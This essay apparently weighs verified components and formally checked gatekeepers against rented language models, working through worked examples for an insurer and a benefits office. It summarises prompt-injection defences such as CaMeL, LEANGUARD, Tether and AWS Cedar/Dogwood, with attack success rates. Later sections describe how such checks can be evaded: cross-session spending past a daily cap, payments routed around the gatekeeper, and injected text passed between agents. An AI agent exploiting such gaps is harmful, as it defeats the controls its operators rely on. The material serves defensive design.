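To find warning signs earlier, the insurer could switch off the harness's rules one at a time in a test copy each year. It could then work out the share of rules that can be switched off without making a test fail and that nobody on the staff can explain. If that share rises from 10 per cent to 40 per cent in three years, the insurer should expect trouble at the next change of model, even if the last one went smoothly.

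## Could a guaranteed-safe component replace a model already in use?

A harness full of rules that nobody can explain makes it even harder to switch to a guaranteed-safe component than to a new model, because someone must write down the rules the component has to obey before anyone can prove that it obeys them.

### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can audit. The strongest evidence is a proof that covers every possible input, but a proved limit on the risk also counts.

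Without a world model, a verifier can only prove which outputs a system produces from which inputs. It could prove that an insurer's software never pays more than the policy limit. To prove that no customer waits all winter for a flooded kitchen to be repaired, it would also need a model of plumbers, banks and the weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. Among world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges, through handwritten rules for a few narrow properties, to a complete account of everything people want. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the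 people around it.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of their own compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead help to discover algorithms, which AI would then write out as ordinary code with a proof attached. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept any kind of AI, as long as the verifier can establish that its output meets the specification.

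### Why easy swaps between models prove little

Verint and the Pentagon both replaced one general model with another. Verint could keep its prompt because both models can follow ordinary English and fill in missing details sensibly. If the insurer instructs a model to pay "reasonable" plumbing costs, any good model will do something acceptable. But before anyone can prove that a component follows that instruction, somebody has to define "reasonable", perhaps as no more than 20 per cent above a price list. The verified component might then reject an invoice from an island where plumbers charge double, which the old model would have accepted.

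The switching inequality therefore needs four more terms. Write F for the cost of writing the specification and any world model, P for the cost of the proof, k for the monthly cost of work that the new component can't do, and h for the harm it avoids each month. Replacing the model pays if

(g + h − k)/(1 + r) + (g + h − k)/(1 + r)² + … + (g + h − k)/(1 + r)^T > S + F + P

In a swap between two general models, F and P are zero and k is usually small, so the surveys and migrations in earlier sections provide evidence about only one cost, S. With a guaranteed-safe component, the monthly gain g must also account for upkeep, because someone has to revise the specification and the proof whenever the rules change. The institution must also decide whose harm to count in h. Unlike the insurer, a public body should count the losses of the people it serves, even though those losses may not appear in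 its budget.

### A benefits office

Imagine an office that decides 2,000 applications a month for help with rent. A rented model reads the applicants' letters and payslips, applies the eligibility rules and sets the payments. It gets 80 applications wrong each month:

| Part of the work | Errors a month | Can anyone specify it? | What could replace the model now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading letters and payslips | 40 | No, because nobody can define what every letter means | Only people |
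| Fixed eligibility rules, such as 90 days' residence | 20 | Yes | A verified component |
| Eligibility questions that need judgement, such as whether two people live as a couple | 10 | Only partly | Only people |
| Setting the payment | 10 | Yes | A verified component |

Suppose the law sets the monthly payment by this formula:

payment = max(0, min(rent, 600) − 0.4 × max(0, income − 800))

A tenant with a rent of 700 and an income of 1,200 receives 600 − 160 = 440. A verifier can prove, without a world model, that the component follows the formula for every possible rent and income. This means the component never pays anyone more than 600 and never pays people more because they earn more.

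If the language model misreads the payslip and records an income of 120, however, the component will pay 600. That is 160 too much, and the proof still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what a proof is worth when its assumptions sometimes fail. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the proved property holds in reality with probability at least

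(1 − ε)^n

The same calculation works for facts taken from letters. If each application depends on ten facts and the model misreads at most one fact in 500, at least 0.998^10, or about 98 per cent, of applications will reach the component with correct facts. Up to 40 a month will contain at least one error. The figure of one in 500 comes from testing, so the office must measure it again whenever it changes the model that reads the letters. The proof about payments would still hold after that change, because it concerns only the component.

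A safety proof is sometimes possible even when people are unpredictable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. For example, the office could prove that its software either decides each application within 30 days or passes it to a member of staff, even if the applicant sends the documents late, twice or never. Proving that no family loses its home because of a late payment would require a trustworthy model of how landlords and banks behave, which nobody has.

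The component would prevent the 30 monthly errors in fixed rules and payments. If each error costs 100 in corrections, appeals and hardship, h is 3,000. Suppose that staff must now handle 50 unusual applications that the old model dealt with, at 20 each, so k is 1,000. A smaller bill for the language model just covers the upkeep of the specification, so g is zero and the office gains 2,000 a month. Suppose also that S is 40,000, F is 50,000 (100 days of lawyers' and programmers' time) and P is 10,000. Without discounting, the results are:

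| Assumption | One-off cost to the office | Months to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The office pays for everything | 100,000 | 50 |
| Proof is free | 90,000 | 45 |
| The specification costs half as much | 75,000 | 37.5 |
| 50 offices share the specification and the proof | 41,200 | About 21 |

If the proof took no time, the office would save only five months. Sharing between offices would help far more, and is realistic because they all apply the same law.

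The office could also have programmers write ordinary code from the same specification and test it without proving it correct, which would be cheaper. Governments calculated benefits this way long before language models existed. If that code prevented 28 of the 30 errors, the proof would add 10,000 to the cost and only 200 to the monthly benefit, so it would take 50 months to pay for itself. If the proof cost 1,000, it would take five months. In this example, most of the improvement comes from writing the rules down and having ordinary code apply them instead of the language model. Cheaper proof matters mainly to institutions that have already made that change.

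Removing the language model altogether would cost more than it saved. If staff read all 2,000 applications at 6 each, k would rise by 12,000 a month, while eliminating every error would save only 8,000. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about AI in general, similarly argues that verified software built with AI's help is welcome but uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI.

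### How fast is proof getting cheaper?

The clearest evidence comes from formalising mathematical proofs, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check every step. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. By August 2026, a team using AI agents had done more than that in about seven months. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, still thought the complete classification was very far off.

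The company Axiom Math announced the complete classification less than two months after that article appeared. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nine days later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

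Anthropic has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem twice, which allows a rough comparison of costs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this was the last theorem left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) and from Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The last row applies the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $40 per million output tokens, to both runs:

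| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens, with a researcher's direction | 1,000, without it |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Cost of output | $240,000 | $80,000 |

These sums leave out the cost of the text that the agents read, which can add substantially to the total. The comparison also makes the November run look better than it should, because its agents started with 47 lemmas from the September proof and a list of 59 intermediate statements to aim for. Even so, costs on this scale for one of the hardest proofs in mathematics suggest that a proof about a benefits formula should soon cost very little.

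The evidence on ordinary software is less direct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that worked out how a neural network was adding numbers and rewrote the method in Python. The Python code was then proved to add any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. People have also verified real systems by hand. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites seL4, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But proving a system correct has historically taken steeply more effort as the system gets larger. Ammann directs a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that is trying to change this. An ARIA essay, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, treats it as an open question whether AI can help secure industry-grade software by proof.

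In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed four steps for producing code that carries its own proof: find an algorithm, write a specification, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. They thought the last two were the hard ones. AI has since become much better at both, which leaves the specification as the main obstacle for an office like this one. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A computer checks Axiom's 43 million lines, but a person still has to compare the benefits specification with the law.

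In the mathematics projects, people had already done that part of the work. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic's first proof followed a 1995 exposition of the human proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the blueprint that Axiom gave its agents at the start. Axiom still had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. When mathematicians find a gap in an argument, they can look for another way to prove the theorem. But if two benefits rules contradict each other, a programmer has no authority to choose between them, and the office may have to wait for a court ruling or a change in the law.

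AI can reduce F by drafting the specification and searching it for contradictions. But a proof can't establish how often employers print the wrong income on a payslip, so people have to collect that kind of fact. For example, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a start-up, HASH, that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains as part of its work to model those chains mathematically.

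### Objections to verifying AI

Critics of formal verification argue that the world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, a verifier would still need accurate data about starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* suggests that one kind of biological proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The critics say engineers have understood these limits for decades, and are puzzled that leading supporters of verification mostly dismiss them.

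One defender accepts most of the specific criticisms but not the conclusion, arguing that the modest use of formal methods in the past may be a poor guide to the future. Over the next decade, on this view, institutions will probably face much more powerful adversaries, and AI will become much better at mathematics. The proofs of autumn 2026 support the prediction about mathematics, but they don't resolve the objection about data, because a better prover still can't verify that an applicant's payslip is genuine.

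Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer for the benefits office, which can state that its guarantee covers payments based on correctly recorded facts and then measure how often the recorded facts are wrong.

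They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument seems less helpful to an institution, because an AI's ability to predict events doesn't give an inspector a model to read and check.

Chip designers often use formal proof on smaller parts of a design and randomised tests on the whole. They can also arrange a design to make proof easier. One team proved a double-precision division circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing by dividing the problem into pieces. The benefits office would be doing much the same if it proved the payment formula correct and tested the reading of letters.

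### Where ARIA's programme stands

In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme's aims have since changed considerably. It has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and the first author of the 2024 paper, as expecting general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, then dropped a planned round of funding for software-controlled physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded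 Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Security is a sensible place to start. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and attackers search for the rare flaws that testing misses. At the benefits office, most errors are accidents that ordinary tests would find, so a proof adds less. Institutions will therefore probably be able to get a verified firewall well before a verified replacement for a model that handles applications.

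The grants also suggest that the imagined office's budget is optimistic. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises between £2.5 million and £3.5 million for each team that builds a product. Those products are much larger than a benefits formula and have to withstand attack. But if the office's specification and proof did cost £3 million, 50 offices would have to split the cost to bring each share down to £60,000, the example's figure for a single office.

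### Does each retirement create an opening?

When a provider retires a model, the office has to migrate anyway, so it may look like a good time to bring in a verified component. Suppose moving to the provider's successor model costs 25,000, including 15,000 to retest the whole workflow. If the office adds the component at the same time, it can retest once, and the component's extra cost falls from 100,000 to 85,000.

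Later model retirements would also cost less, because the fixed rules and payments would no longer depend on the language model. If that saved 10,000 a year, the monthly gain would rise from 2,000 to about 2,800, and the office would recover the 85,000 in about 30 months instead of 50.

The difficulty is finishing the component before the old model is retired. Sixty days' notice is about 43 working days, and the specification alone takes 100 days of work. Three people could finish it in 34 working days if the lawyers never had to wait for an answer, which would leave nine for the proof, the testing and the official approvals. ARIA's security projects work in eight-week sprints, which just fit within the notice period, but their teams are specialists with millions of pounds to spend. The provider's successor model is available on the first day and accepts the same prompt. Few of the programmers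 in Kim's study changed provider when a model was retired, even though switching didn't require them to write a specification.

An office that waits for the retirement notice will almost certainly switch to the successor model. It would do better to start earlier, with the payment formula, and have the old model record each applicant's rent and income in named fields. The component could then take its inputs from any model that fills in the same fields. If a national agency wrote the specification for all 50 offices and kept it up to date, each office could have the component ready before its next retirement notice and need the 60 days only to connect and test it.

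## Can verified checks be placed around a model instead of replacing it?

The benefits office needed a full specification before a verified component could take over any of the model's work, but a verified gatekeeper can start with a much smaller one. The model stays in use, with no need to prove anything about it, and proposes an action, such as a payment. The gatekeeper, a small verified component, checks the proposal against the specification. If the check fails, the system falls back on a safe default, such as a simpler program, a member of staff or taking no action.

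### Simplex and shields

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and then check that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

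Verified checks can be placed around a model when checking its output is easier than producing it, just as checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. In an aircraft, nobody may be able to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Sha's design checks whether the aircraft would still be stable after obeying it. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. Engineers have to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs in time and works correctly.

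Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied a similar idea to programs that learn by trial and error. They construct a gatekeeper, which they call a shield, in five steps:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a set of states and transitions in which breaking the rule leads to an error state.
2. Write a second automaton for what the surroundings might do. It can be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.
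3. Combine the two into a game. In each turn the surroundings choose an event and the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it breaks the rule.
4. Find the winning region. Start with every state that obeys the rule, remove those from which the surroundings could force a violation whatever the system did, and repeat until no more drop out.
5. Allow an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

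Step 4 makes the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the water in a tank must stay below 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the level could rise by six litres before the valve can close.

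They prove that the learner can't break the rule as long as the second automaton is accurate, and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits that automaton. One version of the shield corrects the agent's choice afterward. This suits a rented model, because the model needs no retraining and no information about the shield.

### An agent that pays suppliers

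Suppose the insurer lets an agent spend up to 3,000 a day on plumbers. The agent can pay an invoice of 1,000, call out an emergency plumber, or wait. An emergency plumber sends a bill for 1,000 or 2,000 later the same day, and the bank pays it automatically. Only one such bill can be outstanding at a time.

A state consists of the amount paid so far and whether a bill is outstanding. Eight states are within the limit. If the agent has paid 3,000 and a bill is outstanding, the total will certainly go over. If it has paid 2,000 and a bill is outstanding, the total will go over if the bill is for 2,000. Step 4 removes these two states. In the other six, the agent can stay within the limit by waiting, so they form the winning region:

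| Paid today | Bill outstanding? | Pay an invoice | Call an emergency plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1,000 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2,000 | No | Allowed | Blocked |
| 3,000 | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0 | Yes | Allowed | Not possible |
| 1,000 | Yes | Blocked | Not possible |

An agent that has already paid 2,000 can call a plumber without paying anything at that moment. A program that compared only completed payments with the limit would allow the call, and total spending for the day could reach 4,000.

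Real payment agents have the same problem when they make several payments at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by recording a reservation before each action runs and keeping it if nobody knows whether the payment went through.

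The insurer can therefore rule out the agent spending more than 3,000 in a day, provided that no emergency bill exceeds 2,000 and every payment passes through the gatekeeper. If the agent can send money another way, the proof is of little use. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) depends on the same kind of complete interception.

A forged invoice for 1,000 passes every check in the table, so a forger could collect 3,000 a day, or 750,000 over 250 working days. The loss could be larger without a limit, so the limit is useful but hardly reassuring. The insurer could also have the agent pay only accounts on an approved list. That would stop a forger with an unknown account, but not an approved plumber who bills for work never done, because nobody can write a checkable rule for whether a pipe really burst.

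The insurer also needs to choose the gatekeeper's default carefully. Blocking a payment protects the insurer's money, but refusing to send an emergency plumber leaves a customer's kitchen flooding. A request for a plumber should go to a person instead, so the gatekeeper works well only if the insurer still has staff who can deal with it.

### Checks for language-model agents

Researchers have built several gatekeepers of this kind for language models. Many aim to stop prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or document gives the model instructions the user didn't intend. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. The other reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Text hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a payment to the program. It could still change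 a value, such as the amount, so CaMeL also records where each value came from and can block a payment that uses a value from an untrusted source.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models from three developers. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The few that succeeded with CaMeL did so because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents reduced the rate to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks may be too weak to measure what CaMeL adds to a strong model.

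CaMeL checks each action as it happens, while *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs, by turning it into states and transitions and searching every path. It can therefore enforce rules about what must happen later, such as that the agent must eventually close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* could express 22 of 28 CaMeL rules this way. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a file.

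LEANGUARD checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, the language used for the mathematical proofs described earlier. Sankar and colleagues tried it on simulated customer-service work with five Qwen models of different sizes. The agents made no forbidden changes to records with LEANGUARD, compared with at least 33 without it, in 28 of 1,390 runs.

Agents that write software are harder to check, because a single command can do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the rules permit what the command did. If an agent copies a secret file into a report, Tether treats the report as secret too, and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, which excludes harm that depends purely on meaning and breaks no rule about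 files or networks.

| System | Covered by proof | Tested or taken on trust | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps (an argument about the design) | The program that enforces this, which misses some dependencies | 21.6 points of task success on average, 13.4 with the two strongest models |
| CaMeLoT | The modelled plan obeys the chosen rules on every path | The translation of the plan into states | 24 of 97 harmless tasks blocked, 7 of which CaMeL completed |
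| LEANGUARD | The checker applies its rules exactly as their formal meaning requires | Whether the rules match the company's policy, and whether its records are right | 3.8 points, or 1.8 if the agent learns why an action failed |
| Tether | The rules guarantee stated properties, such as no network access after reading a secret file | The method of working out what a command did | 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs blocked, on two benchmarks |

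The losses were measured on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. CaMeL's loss seems to shrink as models improve, because a better model can plan more of the work before seeing the data. LEANGUARD's loss of 1.8 points is about 25 of the 1,390 runs, and the difference could be chance. If staff finish each of those tasks at a cost of 20, the total is 500. Leaving aside the cost of writing the rules, LEANGUARD would then be worth using if each of the 28 runs with forbidden changes did more than about 18 in damage.

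A check that blocks nearly every action is easy to prove safe, but strict rules can greatly reduce the useful work agents complete. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents to read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on useful tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. LEANGUARD also doesn't check what an agent writes to customers. In customer service and travel, attacks that do harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.0 per cent without LEANGUARD.

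The rules can also be wrong, and a proof can't detect that a rule misstates the company's policy. A language model helped draft LEANGUARD's rules for the customer-service tests, and people corrected them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes several other systems that use a language model to turn written policies into checks. NOMOS itself uses a language model in only one of its four stages and runs its checks without one.

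### Policy checks in a commercial platform

AWS has sold a similar product since March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026). The product sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every action unless a rule permits it. Customers write the rules in a language called Cedar, or describe them in English for a model to translate.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes Cedar Analysis, a program that turns the rules into formulas so that the company can prove things about them. It can detect a rule that never allows anything, or one that cancels another out. It can also determine whether an edited set of rules permits more than the old one. For example, a customer might add a condition to an exception to make the rules stricter, but actually let more orders through. *If Agents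 Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that AWS has used Lean to verify the translation into formulas. None of this proves that the agent does its work well or that the customer chose the right rules.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can cap a single payment but can't add up a day's payments. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents that take many steps. To address this limitation, AWS created Dogwood, which adds rules about earlier actions. One of AWS's sample rules allows a transfer only to an account that appeared in a lookup within the past hour. But Cedar's analysis tools don't work on these rules, so customers who need such rules can prove less about their policies.

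A Dogwood rule also can't enforce the insurer's daily limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history covers only one session, and that the software making the request supplies the session's identifier. An agent working over ten sessions could therefore pay 30,000 in a day without breaking a 3,000 limit. The insurer would have to keep the daily total somewhere all sessions share, such as its payment system. AWS doesn't say how many useful tasks its checks block, but customers can find out by running a rule in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them.

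### Do gatekeepers reduce lock-in?

A gatekeeper's rules are about payments and records, so they don't need rewriting when the model changes. Sankar and colleagues used the same rules with all five models, though the models were all from one family. CaMeL worked with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Early on, Simplex's developers also wanted a way to try new components in a running system. They were concerned that factories and armed forces kept outdated computers because upgrades were too risky.

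The insurer would still save only a modest amount. Moving its hosted agent to another provider costs 85,000, which is the original 60,000 plus 25,000 for the agent. A separate gatekeeper would save the insurer the 7,500 cost of rebuilding permissions and approvals, and perhaps 2,500 of testing that only checks whether the agent obeys payment rules. The move would still cost about 75,000, because the insurer would have to test whether the new model reads invoices properly.

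Regulated institutions could save more if a regulator approved a gatekeeper once and then let them change the model behind it, because recertification would no longer delay every upgrade. Sha describes a similar arrangement in aircraft, where an autopilot certified to the highest safety level takes commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above a lower level. Approving only the gatekeeper seems plausible for limits on payments or drug doses, but much less so for a model that diagnoses disease, because a gatekeeper can't detect a wrong diagnosis that looks like a normal one.

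An insurer that used such checks could become less dependent on the company that makes its model, but more dependent on the policy language and the company that hosts its rules. Cedar is open source and belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, so Cedar rules are fairly portable. Dogwood is also free to copy, but InfoQ reports that AWS intends the published interpreter for testing, not production. An insurer that left AWS would need another way to run its Dogwood rules and keep a trustworthy log of its agents' actions. While it stays, the gateway and all the tools under those rules must be in one AWS account and region.

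Moving the rules should be manageable while there are few of them. LEANGUARD's rules for retail, airline and telecom work are 583 lines long, far shorter than an old COBOL system. But companies keep changing permissions, and *Agenra* (2026) notes that each revision must keep every declared workflow working, including those nobody tested. It offers a proved method for checking, within set bounds, that the new rules still allow the sequences of actions the old ones did. Without such a check, people may become afraid to change the rules, as they did with old software.

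### Gatekeeping or replacement?

The benefits office could try a gatekeeper before replacing anything. Suppose the gatekeeper costs 20,000, blocks payments above 600 and payments to anyone without 90 days' recorded residence, and sends those cases to staff. Each month it catches 15 of the 80 errors, which saves 1,500, but it also stops 20 correct decisions, for example because a date is missing. Staff review all 35 cases at 20 each, or 700 in total, so the office gains 800 a month before counting the 20,000.

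| | Gatekeeper | Verified replacement for rules and payments |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors prevented each month | 15 | 30 |
| Net gain each month | 800 | 2,000 |
| Months to recover the cost | 25 | 50 |
| Specification needed first | Two limits | All the fixed rules and the payment formula |
| What remains unproved | Every decision within the limits, and the facts from letters | Questions of judgement, and the facts from letters |

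A gatekeeper can keep an unverified model in use for longer by removing the errors that made replacing it worthwhile. Once the gatekeeper is running, replacing the model would add only 1,200 a month to what the office already gains. Even if reusing the two limits reduced the cost of replacement to 90,000, the office would need 75 months to recover the money, compared with 50 before the gatekeeper was added.

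That may be the right outcome if the remaining errors are small and staff can correct them. It is more worrying if managers think "verified" describes the whole system and stop checking the model's other decisions. The office should keep sampling decisions that the gatekeeper allowed, since any errors it can't detect will be among them.

The office should replace the model for calculating payments. To check whether 440 is exactly the right payment, a gatekeeper has to calculate the right payment, and the office might as well pay that amount. Gatekeeping is more useful where a rule can exclude bad actions without identifying the best one, as with spending limits and lists of approved accounts.

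The time each check takes is rarely a reason to prefer one over the other. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured a median of less than a millisecond per check. CaMeL is an exception, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lighter defences. The time needed to introduce the component matters more. The full specification is hard to finish in the notice period before a model is retired, but the office could write two limits in a few days and, while the old model is still running, record what they would have blocked.
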